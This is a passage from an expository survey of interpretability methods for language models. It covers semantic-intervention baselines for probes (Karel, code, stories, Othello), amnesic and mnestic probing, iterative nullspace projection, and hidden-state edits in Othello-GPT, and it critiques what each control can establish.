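The probe's raw accuracy is higher for the free states. Most of this accuracy is no evidence that the language model tracks the robot, because a probe can predict free states almost as well under meanings that the model never encountered. Jin and Rinard conclude that a higher raw score doesn't necessarily mean that the language model does the task better.

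The mediated scores don't settle the comparison either. The gap is 4 points on free states and 12 on bound states, but this doesn't show that the language model learned less about the free states, because those come mostly from short stretches of program. If programs of every length from 1 to 15 were equally common and every state counted equally, about four fifths of the free states would come from the first five commands. After so few commands, a probe has less to execute under either set of meanings.

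The new labels are also easier to guess from the true state early in a program. Suppose the robot starts facing north and all five commands are equally likely. The true heading alone then predicts the heading under the cycle with 80% accuracy after one command, 52% after two and 37% after three. Even if the language model stored the heading perfectly, the gap for headings could be at most 20 points after one command. To compare what the model encodes about bound and free states, an experimenter would need to report the gap separately for each number of commands, along with the largest gap possible for that number.

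#### Deeper probes

For both kinds of knowledge, the mediated score was about 3 points higher with MLP-2 than with MLP-1. In the earlier experiment, the adversarial gap for the current state halved between the same two probe sizes. The newer result fits the view that the extra layer helps a probe read a nonlinear encoding more than it helps the probe compute the alternative states.

This wasn't true of every measurement. MLP-2 had the highest raw score on all four but the highest mediated score on only two. MLP-1 had a substantially higher mediated score than MLP-2 on deductive bias. The linear probe had the lowest raw and mediated scores on all four.

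#### A valid baseline with no gap

Jin and Rinard also tried swapping "turn left" and "turn right", which produced a gap near zero. By the renaming argument, this swap is as valid a baseline as swapping "move" and "turn left", and its gap equals the indirect effect. The near-zero gap therefore means that a language model trained in a world with left and right exchanged would be about as useful for reading the real robot's states as the original model.

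This is less surprising than it sounds, because the other language model could track its own robot perfectly and a probe could learn to undo the left-right reflection. The indirect effect measures the advantage of training on M over training on M′. When the two worlds are similar, that advantage can be tiny, however much the language model has learned. The validity conditions protect against false positives but not against false negatives like this one.

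#### A record shaped by meaning

A positive indirect effect shows that the robot's rules influenced the hidden states in a way that helped the probe. Jin and Rinard take this to mean that the language model learned the latent variables. But the inequalities don't exclude the weaker possibility that the language model learned that left and right turns cancel out, and stores the two commands as opposite vectors, without adding up the turns to get a heading.

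The true heading would then be easier for a probe to compute than the heading under the cycle, where "turn left" and "turn right" no longer cancel. A language model trained in the cycle world would instead store "turn right" and "move" as opposites, which would help the probe less with the true heading. The gap and both effects could all be positive even though the probe, not the language model, added up the turns. The language model would have learned something about what the commands mean, which is more than the text's form, but it wouldn't be tracking the robot.

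Limiting the probe would help separate these cases. A linear probe can't reliably add up turns, so a large mediated score for it would be good evidence that the language model had done the adding. In this experiment, the linear probe's mediated scores were positive but the smallest of the three.

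## Using changed meanings outside the grid world

Jin and Rinard had an interpreter for Karel, and they could freely swap the meanings of its five commands and still run every program. To use the semantic intervention baseline on another kind of text, an experimenter needs a procedure that computes the meaning of any text in her dataset, and operations whose meanings she can swap without changing the text. The new labels should be about as hard to compute as the old ones, but the old labels shouldn't determine them. The text also shouldn't favour one meaning over the other, as the final grids in Karel's prompts did.

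Code, stories and board games meet these requirements to different degrees. Nobody appears to have run the experiments proposed for them here.

### Code that updates variables

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, built an interpreter for a small version of C whose rules can be changed. In one condition, + subtracts and − adds, and several other pairs of operators also swap meanings. They put the rules in the prompt and asked 11 language models to work out what the programs did. Accuracy on the variables' final values reached 90% under the usual rules, but fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the meanings changed and the programs became more complex.

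This experiment tests whether a model can follow unfamiliar rules, and it doesn't use a probe. The same interpreter could produce labels for a probe, but the prompt would have to leave out the new rules, because otherwise the hidden states might reflect those rules.

Some exchanges of meaning would make poor baselines. Suppose *x* starts at 3 and a program adds 2 and then subtracts 1, so *x* becomes 5 and then 4. If + and − trade meanings, *x* becomes 1 and then 2. The new value is always 6 minus the old one, so a probe can convert one into the other, as it could when left and right turns traded meanings. Also, if + means subtraction, a loop that adds 1 to a counter until it reaches 10 will never end, so the rest of the program will have no labels.

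Swapping addition and multiplication in programs without loops would work better. Suppose *x* starts at 3, and each line either adds 2 or multiplies by 2, then takes the remainder after division by 7 to keep the numbers small. After two lines, the value of *x* under the original meanings (the old value) still determines its value under the swapped meanings (the new value), but after three lines it doesn't. "Add, add, add" and "multiply, add, multiply" both leave *x* at 2 under the original meanings, but at 3 and 5 under the swapped ones. A probe given only the old value can predict the new one correctly for at most six of the eight three-line programs, or 75%. If both kinds of line are equally common, the new values are also no harder to compute from a plain record of the lines than the old ones.

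Existing studies could add a baseline of this kind. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed six models that had to follow a variable's value through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe still found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the candidate values would. The model may have computed the value without reporting it, or the probe may have computed it from a record of the assignments. A second probe, trained on the values the programs would produce if their operators were exchanged, would help distinguish these explanations.

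*CodeRL+* (2025) trained linear probes to predict the final values of variables in code that models had written, and treated a lower error as a sign that a model's hidden states fit the code's execution better. But each probe was trained on its own model's programs, so the errors may also differ because some models' programs have values that are easier to predict. Running every program again under changed meanings would give each model its own baseline.

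### Stories that move objects

A story such as "Mary puts the key in the drawer, then moves it to the bag" is a poor choice because the text names each new location, so the latest one mentioned is usually the answer. If "drawer" and "bag" swap meanings, the new labels are just the old ones with the two names exchanged.

The events need to act on the previous arrangement, as in "the red and blue boxes trade contents". Even then, a story with three boxes and only such trades can't provide a useful baseline. Suppose "red and blue trade" and "blue and green trade" swap meanings. This has the same effect as swapping the names of the red and green boxes, so for a given starting arrangement, the arrangement under the original meanings determines the arrangement under the changed ones. The same is true of every way of reassigning the three trades' meanings among themselves.

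With five boxes, there are ten possible trades, and exchanging the meanings of just two of them no longer amounts to renaming the boxes. *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (2026) trained small transformers in a world with this structure, which has 120 arrangements of five items and ten actions that each swap two of them. The models saw a starting arrangement and up to six actions, and learned to predict only the final arrangement. This setup has two advantages for a semantic intervention:

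- Every action is reversible. If all 120 starting arrangements are equally common, they remain equally common after any sequence of actions, under any reassignment, so neither set of labels is easier to guess from its frequencies.
- The order of the actions matters for 30 of the 45 pairs of different actions, so a model can't track the arrangement just by counting how often each action has occurred.

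*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) also used rearrangements of three or five items, in a million sequences of 100 steps. But it trained its models to output the arrangement after every step, so a probe can't show whether they would have learned the intermediate arrangements without being taught them. Karel's training text left out the intermediate states so that a probe could test this.

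### Board-game transcripts

In Othello, a player places a disc and turns over any opposing discs caught in a line between it and another of the player's discs. A transcript lists only the squares where players put their discs, so working out the board takes some computation, which a simple program can do.

Reassigning the moves is harder. If each square's name referred to a different square, most transcripts would contain illegal moves. The experimenter could invent a rule for these, such as placing the disc anyway, but the resulting boards would look nothing like those of a real game. Players chose their moves under the original rules, so the transcripts fit the original labels better. A new capture rule would avoid renaming the squares, but it would add an operation the game doesn't have, and the new boards might be harder to compute.

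*MetaOthello* (2026) instead put the alternative worlds into the training data, by training transformers on transcripts from several versions of Othello. Some versions used the same move names but had different rules. Another, called Iago, kept the rules and shuffled the move names. In a model trained on both ordinary Othello and Iago, the probes for the two games looked unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. Rotating one set of probes to fit the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for a random baseline.

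This result supports the renaming argument for valid baselines, which assumes that a model learns equally well regardless of what the commands are called. The support is limited because a single model learned both games, and training on both may have led it to use a shared representation. Two separately trained models would test the assumption more directly.

### Little uptake and one close relative

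No group other than Jin and Rinard's appears to have published a study that uses the semantic intervention baseline. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* cites their work but uses a different control, which is to retrain the probes on shuffled labels. These control probes had an AUC of 0.50, and the paper concludes that the signal comes from the hidden states rather than the probe's capacity. That conclusion is too strong, since shuffled labels don't measure capacity.

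A semantic intervention would be difficult in that study anyway. One of its labels is whether a program passes its tests, which the probes predicted with an AUC of up to 0.83. If + and − swapped meanings in a real codebase, nearly every program would fail its tests, so the new labels would hardly vary.

Nullability, or whether a variable might have no value, is also a property of a program's meaning. dmodel's *how language models understand nullability* tested pretrained models on 15 small programs and trained a probe to detect when code reads a variable that might have no value. An experimenter could swap the meanings of Python's checks "is None" and "is not None", but inside a block that starts with such a check, this would mostly reverse the label. Code that passes a possibly missing value through several functions would be a better test, although dmodel found that models learn to follow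 nullability across a program later than within a small part of it.

#### Wu and colleagues' two logics

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) used a method similar to the semantic intervention before Jin and Rinard proposed it. They trained models from scratch on logical formulas built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". Each training example stated that two formulas had the same truth value. They then used a probe to predict from the hidden states whether two new formulas had the same truth value.

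The probe was 98.8% accurate on a model trained by next-token prediction and 49.9% accurate on a network with random weights. The formulas averaged about 49 tokens, so a probe this simple is unlikely to have evaluated them itself. Accuracy was only 50.5% when the training text left out the reversed form of each equation and statements that a formula equals itself.

Wu and colleagues then changed the meaning but kept the grammar. In the new language, "not true" and "not false" could also reverse the meaning of "true" or "false" elsewhere in the formula. They trained a new model on this language and a probe on its hidden states. In the notation of the previous section, acc(M, M) was 98.8% and acc(M′, M′) was 79.9%. The new language therefore does not satisfy the own-world inequality and would not be a valid baseline for the original.

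A fairer baseline would exchange "and" with "or" in the original language. "True and false" would change from false to true, while "true and true" would stay true, so the old truth value wouldn't determine the new one. If "and" and "or" were equally common in the training text, renaming would guarantee that both validity conditions hold. But "true" and "false" would have to keep their meanings. If they were exchanged too, every formula's truth value would reverse, and any two formulas that had been equal would still be equal, so the probe's labels would not change.

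### Changing the input instead of the labels

Many studies test a probe by editing the text without changing the rules that determine the labels. The edit changes the model's hidden states, and the researchers check whether the probe's answer changes when it should.

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, did this with the roles that variables play in code, such as accumulating a total or holding the best value so far. They edited programs to remove a variable's role and checked whether the probe scored the original higher than the edited version. Across five models, it did in 81.3% to 87.7% of the 1,698 pairs, compared with 75.0% for a classifier that saw only short character sequences from the code. When the probe had to give a yes-or-no answer, it still labeled the role as present in 68% to 71% of the edited programs. The edits usually lowered its score,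 but often not enough to change its answer.

In a separate test, Vasson and colleagues gave the variables neutral names. This lowered the probes' AUC by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, so the probes relied little on the variables' own names. Both tests help show how much the probes rely on surface cues, but neither rules out a probe that computes a variable's role from a good record of the code, because the edits change that record too.

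#### Worlds with two roles exchanged

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) designed pairs of inputs so that some shortcuts couldn't work. Sion tested whether a model's hidden state, just before the model chooses an action, contains information about the path it won't take. Gemma-4-31B-it received the rules of a small graph and chose between actions A and B, which led to separate branches.

The experiment originally used the final state of the path not taken as its target. That state always had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a probe could use the shortcut of finding the smallest number. Sion replaced this target with a state partway along the path. In a preregistered test, the probe got both worlds in a pair right 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used text features and the model's choice.

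A later probe succeeded on 68.8% of pairs, but process of elimination could also explain this result. Only two states were possible at that point, one on each branch. A control that identified the state on the chosen branch and then picked the other succeeded on 81.8%.

The redesigned task puts two possible continuations on the branch not taken. In one world, state B leads to a reward and state C to a dead end. In the paired world, these outcomes are swapped, but the best action and the list of candidates stay the same. The probe has to predict which continuation leads to the reward.

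The probe compares the hidden state before the choice with vectors for B and C, taken from the positions of those names in the input. In one version of the task, the lines that differ between the worlds come after the names and can't affect these vectors, so the vectors are identical in both worlds. A classifier that used only these vectors and the chosen action would give the same answer in both. Since the right answer changes, the classifier would be right in exactly one world if it answered B or C, and its accuracy couldn't exceed 50%.

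In this version, the probe was 52.1% accurate (*p* = 0.18). When the differing lines came before the names, so that the vectors could change too, its accuracy was 70.3%. The same probe had passed two sensitivity checks. In one of them, it identified a state on the chosen branch among twelve candidates 88.6% of the time. An earlier probe had reached only 39.9% on that check, so Sion treated the earlier probe's failure on the main task as inconclusive.

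The chance of getting both worlds in a pair right depends on whether the guesses are independent. Two independent guesses would both be right 25% of the time, but a probe with no information about the roles might tend to give opposite answers in the two worlds, and would then get both right half the time. Sion therefore scored each world separately against 50% and kept related worlds together in the significance test.

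#### What each change can detect

Role-swapped worlds and the semantic intervention rule out different explanations. The table assumes a suitable exchange of meanings and a probe that is strong enough to execute a record but can't easily convert the old answer into the new one.

| What the probe relies on | Accuracy in role-swapped worlds | Gap between the original and changed meanings |
|---|---|---|
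| A feature that is the same in both worlds | At most 50% | Depends on how the feature relates to each set of labels |
| A record of the text, which the probe executes | Can be high | About zero |
| An answer that the model has computed | Can be high | Positive if the probe can't also execute a record |

High accuracy in role-swapped worlds would not rule out the syntactic record hypothesis, because the text differs between the worlds and a probe that executes a record of the text can account for that difference. The semantic intervention addresses this possibility because both of its probes read the same record.

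Changing the input can still expose shortcuts that exchanging meanings would miss. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues used probes on GPT-2 and BERT to predict whether replacing "Yuri Gagarin" with "the first person in space" could change a sentence's meaning. The replacement can change the meaning after "she wants to meet", because she may not know they are the same person, but not after a verb such as "speaks". The probes were 100% accurate on simple sentences, where recognizing the verb was enough. When every sentence contained both kinds of verb, accuracy fell to about 50%. Exchanging the meanings of the two kinds of verb would only have reversed the labels on the simple sentences, and a probe could have learned the reversed labels just as easily.

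### Properties without an alternative world

For some properties, it may be impossible to describe a suitable alternative. Jin and Rinard give the example of parts of speech, and ask what text would look like in a world where "dog" was an adverb. A useful baseline has to imply different training text, and an experimenter who relabels "dog" as an adverb, as in a control task, still doesn't know how people in that world would have written.

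Exchanging "dog" and "quickly" throughout English would not determine the new labels that the semantic intervention needs for the original text. It would describe a different body of text, in which people write "the quickly barked", but the original text contains "the dog barked". Under the new rules, this sentence has an adverb where its subject should be, and no grammar determines how to analyse the rest of it. Karel doesn't have this problem because any command can follow any other, whatever they mean. The experimenter could ignore context and give each word its exchanged tag, but then each word would have a fixed label again.

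Properties such as sentiment pose the same difficulty as grammar. Another world is easier to imagine for sentiment, perhaps one where "terrible" is praise. But the labels usually come from human readers, and no interpreter can compute how those readers would judge a sarcastic review if some words had different meanings.

### Models with unknown training worlds

Changed meanings are also harder to use with large pretrained models, even for code. Jin and Rinard knew which rules had produced every training example, but nobody has a comparable causal model of the web pages, books and code that a large model learned from. Even an operator's real meaning can involve several rules. In Python, + adds numbers and joins pieces of text, and programmers can define other uses. Some of the training text may also explain or use the alternative meanings the experimenter chose.

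The renaming argument also fails, because + and * are unlikely to be equally common in real code or to appear in similar contexts. Programs often come with comments, printed output and worked examples, so the experimenter can't easily tell which intermediate values the training text revealed. She therefore can't separate bound from free states as Jin and Rinard did.

She can still control the programs used for probing. If addition and multiplication are equally common in those programs and neither has a special role, a record with one slot for each line would serve both meanings equally well. A clear gap between the two meanings would then be evidence against such a record, even in a pretrained model. The gap would not give a lower bound on what the model gained from training on real code, because that bound requires the cross-world inequality.

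In small models, a researcher can avoid the problem by training a second model under the changed rules and measuring the indirect effect directly. *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* used models with only 3.2 to 85.2 million parameters and trained three copies of each size. The semantic intervention baseline saves much more computation on large pretrained models, but its validity is hardest to establish there.

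## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

The controls described so far don't change what the trained model computes, so they can't show whether the model uses what the probe reads. For example, a semantic intervention could show that a model encodes the robot's heading even if the model never uses it to choose a command.

To test whether the model uses the information a probe reads, an experimenter has to change that information in the hidden state and see what happens to the output. Suppose the robot is facing east and its goal is one square to the east, so the model is about to write "move". If the experimenter changes the heading in the hidden state to north, a model that relies on it should write "turn right" instead. If the model still writes "move", either it chose the command some other way or the edit didn't change the encoded heading.

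### Properties that couldn't help the model

Models can encode properties that don't help with their training task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then froze the models and trained probes to tell past from present tense in ordinary sentences.

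The probe predicted tense about equally well after either kind of training. For one recurrent network, its accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed-tense training, where chance was 50%. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the comparison with four models and three properties, and probe accuracy never differed by more than 2.7 points between the two kinds of training. The words that carried the property in the probe's training data didn't recur in its test data, so memorizing those words can't explain the result.

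Much of the information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When the same network was trained on the full dataset from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. With random vectors and past-tense training, accuracy was still 63.1%, well above chance.

In an artificial version of the task, the model had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the letter *c* appeared at random in half of the strings. Probes detected the *c* much better than chance, although its presence was irrelevant to the answer. Models with fewer hidden units did the task equally well but encoded the *c* less accurately, so a model may keep irrelevant information partly because it has spare capacity.

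These experiments control which properties were useful during training. Tense may still influence a trained model's answers, because a model may respond to a property that never helped it.

### Erasing a property from the hidden states

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, measured that influence by erasing a property from BERT's hidden states and checking whether the model got worse at predicting words. The method has five steps:

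1. Train a linear probe for the property. Its weights pick out one or more directions in the space of hidden states.
2. Remove those directions from every hidden state. For a single direction *w* of length 1, the new state is *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*. If *w* is the first axis, *h* = (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).
3. Train a new probe on the new states. It will often still succeed, because the property can usually be read along other directions too.
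4. Repeat until a new probe is at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Pass what is left of the hidden states to the model's word-prediction layer and measure how much the predictions change.

The first four steps are an existing algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

Removing directions from a hidden state can damage it even if those directions are unrelated to the property. Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. If that does as much harm, the result is no evidence that the model uses the property. Hewitt and Liang's control task would not work here, because erasing whatever predicts a word's random label also erases the word's identity, which BERT needs for any prediction. In a further control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer.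 If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any change. This accuracy is high because the input still contained the word BERT had to predict. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased |
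|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The result for coarse parts of speech is the easiest to interpret. Erasing this information lowered the model's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by fewer than five. Accuracy recovered fully when the model was given the labels again. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, the erasure mostly affected grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" dropped from 82.3% to 16.6%, while accuracy on nouns dropped only from 42.9% to 34.3%.

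Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels are important for word prediction, but their evidence is weak. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, and removing 738 of them at random destroys almost all the information they hold. When the word was masked, prediction accuracy was 4.7% whether they removed random directions or the ones the probe used.

### Probe accuracy as a guide to use

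Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (a rank correlation of 0.085, *p* = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only six properties the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and because the number of removed directions varied from 22 to 738. Individual cases are more informative. Erasing the start of a phrase did no harm, although its probe beat guessing the most common label by 26 points, while erasing named entities caused a drop of 11 points, although their probe beat that baseline by only seven.

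In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared models instead of properties. They trained three kinds of probe to recover sentences' parse trees from the hidden states of 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs with one acceptable sentence each, and counted how often each model gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability. If the probes measured grammar that the models use, models with better probe scores should have done better on BLiMP.

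The probe scores did not reliably predict the models' accuracy. One widely used kind of probe explained about 5% of the variation between models (*p* = 0.117), and another explained none. Probe scores significantly predicted accuracy on only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words such as "herself" with the noun they refer to. Even that may be a coincidence, because a control probe for word similarity, which is unrelated to grammar, also predicted accuracy on one of the phenomena.

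Agarwal and colleagues also checked in individual sentences whether the probe found the link that mattered for each pair, such as the one between a verb and its subject. The probe and the model succeeded or failed together on only 40% to 60% of pairs. The study didn't edit any hidden states, and a model could be using grammar that it encodes nonlinearly or in another layer. With 32 models, the study could also have missed a modest relation. Still, the way to find out how well a model handles grammar is to test its behaviour directly.

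### When erasing changes nothing

BERT may still use phrase boundaries, even though erasing them did no harm. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested whether harmless erasure shows that a model doesn't use a property, on a task where they knew which properties mattered. The models had to decide whether a sentence implies the same sentence with one noun phrase replaced by another. "I own a dog" implies "I own an animal", but "I don't own a dog" doesn't imply "I don't own an animal". By design, the answer depends only on how the two nouns are related and on whether the context reverses the direction of the inference.

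One of the models, a version of RoBERTa, got 79.8% of the answers right. Erasing the relation between the nouns lowered the probe's accuracy from 80.6% to 40.2%, but the model's accuracy didn't fall. Erasing both properties together made no difference either. Even erasing the correct answer lowered the model's accuracy by only 1.6 points. By the reasoning behind amnesic probing, this would mean that the model hardly uses the information that separates right answers from wrong ones.

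This is probably because INLP removed too little. Each round removes only about as many directions as the property has labels, and these properties had two or three labels in hidden states with many hundreds of dimensions. If the model stores the same information many times over, it can lose a few copies without any effect. The phrase boundaries in BERT also had only two labels each, so the model may have used them after all.

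Rozanova and colleagues proposed the opposite test, mnestic probing, which deletes everything except the directions that the probes found. They restored those directions a few at a time and measured the model's accuracy. Accuracy rose steeply when they restored the directions for the correct answer or for the two properties combined, much faster than with random directions. It rose nearly as steeply for the relation between the nouns. For the direction of the inference, it didn't rise much faster than one would expect from restoring any part of the hidden state, so they drew no conclusion about that property.

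Mnestic probing can show that certain directions are enough for the model's final classifier, but not that the classifier needs them. Even three random directions gave the model its original accuracy in some draws, though far lower accuracy in others. A comparison with only one random draw, as in Elazar and colleagues' experiments, could therefore make a property look irrelevant by chance.

### Why removing one direction isn't enough

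Many experimenters skip the repetition in INLP and remove only the direction that the first probe found. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested whether this removes the property. Jiang trained small networks of five architectures on three tasks, such as tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd or even, then removed the probe's direction and trained a fresh probe on the altered hidden states. In 58 of the 60 networks, the fresh probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

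Jiang explains this with a hidden state that stores a value *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*). If the first probe reads the first number, removing that probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the second. The model's accuracy will collapse if its later layers read the first number, but won't change if they read the second. The hidden state still contains *y* in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

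On parity and on a task about reordering three items, removing one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing up to 100 of the 128 directions with INLP reduced accuracy above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%.

However, many of these erasures were incomplete, which makes the large drops harder to interpret than Jiang suggests. In the LSTM networks trained on parity, a fresh probe was still 86% accurate after 100 removals, compared with 50% for chance. As in Jiang's own example, the model may have been reading the copy that the experimenter deleted. The Mamba-2 networks give better evidence, because a fresh probe's accuracy fell to 52% and the networks lost 97% of their accuracy on parity.

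Even complete linear erasure doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. In one network with the original Mamba architecture, a fresh probe's accuracy on parity fell to 51% after erasure, yet the network lost no accuracy. It presumably relied on a form of the information that a linear probe can't read. Similarly, when Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn, probes on the following layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

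A model's output may also stay the same after an experimenter erases a property from a place where the model was using it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the "hydra effect", in which other pathways in a network compensate for the removed part.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

An experimenter who replaces a property's value instead of erasing it can predict a specific change in the output. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent World Representations* with Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on transcripts of 20 million random legal games. The model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. A nonlinear probe misclassified as few as 1.7% of the board's squares, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights.

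To turn a white disc black, Li and colleagues kept the probe fixed and changed the hidden state until the probe read the new board:

*x*′ ← *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

Here *x* is the hidden state, *p*(*x*) the probe's reading, *B*′ the edited board, *L* the mismatch between the reading and that board, and α the step size. The edit uses the gradient descent that normally trains a probe, but it changes the hidden state instead of the probe's weights. Later layers can still draw on the unedited hidden states of earlier moves, so Li and colleagues repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards.

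They then checked the model's next moves against the edited board. If that board had eight legal moves, they took the model's eight most likely moves and counted both the illegal ones and the legal ones it had missed. Over 1,000 edited boards, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edits and 0.12 after. Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, so the model can't have memorized the right moves for them from its training games. On those boards, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

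The edit also works with a linear probe. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, flipped a disc by adding a linear probe's direction for "mine" (the current player's) or "yours" (the opponent's) to the hidden states. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Removing a disc by adding the direction for "empty" reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

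Board tracking doesn't fully explain the model's play. From about the 30th move, the right moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board could, so the model may have a shortcut for late positions. But edits to the board still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for choosing moves.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learned the board layout. Their result makes it less likely that the encoding is specific to one small model, but it doesn't alone show that all seven use the encoding.

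### What edits and changed meanings can each establish

The edits are evidence that Othello-GPT uses the board state. Changing the probe's labels could not have provided this evidence. The edits also count against the syntactic record hypothesis in this case. If the hidden states held only a list of moves, an edit would have to turn that list into one that produces the new board, but no legal game produces the unreachable boards.

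Conversely, changed meanings can reveal a property that the model encodes but doesn't use. An edit wouldn't reveal it, because the output wouldn't change. Changed meanings also help separate the model's contribution to the probe's accuracy from the probe's own. An edit can't do this, because a probe may compute many of its answers itself and still find a direction that affects the output.

A successful edit can also mislead, because the altered hidden state may be one that the model never produces by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that changing part of a hidden state can activate a pathway that doesn't normally carry the property. The output then changes as predicted, but for the wrong reason. The semantic intervention avoids this problem because it doesn't change the hidden states.

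Jin and Rinard's main probes read the heading as it would be after the command that the model was about to write. Overwriting that heading might just overwrite the choice of command, which would change the output even if the model had never used the heading. An experimenter testing whether the model uses the heading should instead edit the heading from before the command.

### Maps that fit any network

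Causal abstraction extends such edits from a single property to a whole algorithm. It uses a fitted alignment map between the model's hidden states and the algorithm's variables. For the robot, an experimenter would run the model on two programs, replace the heading in the first run with the heading from the second, and check whether the model continues as the algorithm predicts. The share of trials in which it does is the interchange intervention accuracy.

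A flexible alignment map, like a probe, can learn to solve the task itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* found maps with near-perfect accuracy even for randomly initialized Pythia language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. A random network has learned nothing about such sentences, so the maps' high accuracy is not evidence of a learned algorithm. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem but may miss anything the model encodes nonlinearly.

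This objection applies less to the Othello-GPT results, even though Li and colleagues used a nonlinear probe. Researchers usually train an alignment map to make the transfers produce the right output, but Li and colleagues trained their probe only to read the board, not to make edits produce the right moves. Nanda and colleagues' edits worked just as well with directions from a linear probe.

### Controls for a hidden-state intervention

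An experimenter who removes a property should compare the effect with that of removing equally many random directions, over many random draws. The comparison should also cover several sizes, because removing enough directions harms the model whichever ones they are. On a bracket-matching task, removing 100 random directions reduced the above-chance accuracy of Jiang's networks by 31% to 64%. With 32 directions, the difference was much clearer for the transformer, which lost 83% when the probe's directions were removed and 4% when random ones were.

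It also helps to check how much the hidden states vary along the probe's direction. In a pretrained Mamba model, they varied no more along the parity direction than along a random one, so removing that direction could hardly have had an effect. Jiang disregards single-direction results unless the probe's direction has at least three times as much variation as random ones.

After erasing a property, the researcher should train a fresh probe on the altered hidden states to check that the property is gone. Even if a linear probe fails, an MLP probe may still detect the property in a nonlinear form. The probe and the edit must also apply to the same vector, which is easy to get wrong. In Mamba models, for example, one of the vectors that a layer returns doesn't yet include that layer's output.

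Finally, a researcher should repeat the procedure on a network with random weights, especially if the procedure fits an alignment map to the model's outputs. This control is less useful for plain erasure, because a random network usually has little accuracy to lose. An untrained Othello-GPT, for example, picks an illegal move 93% of the time.
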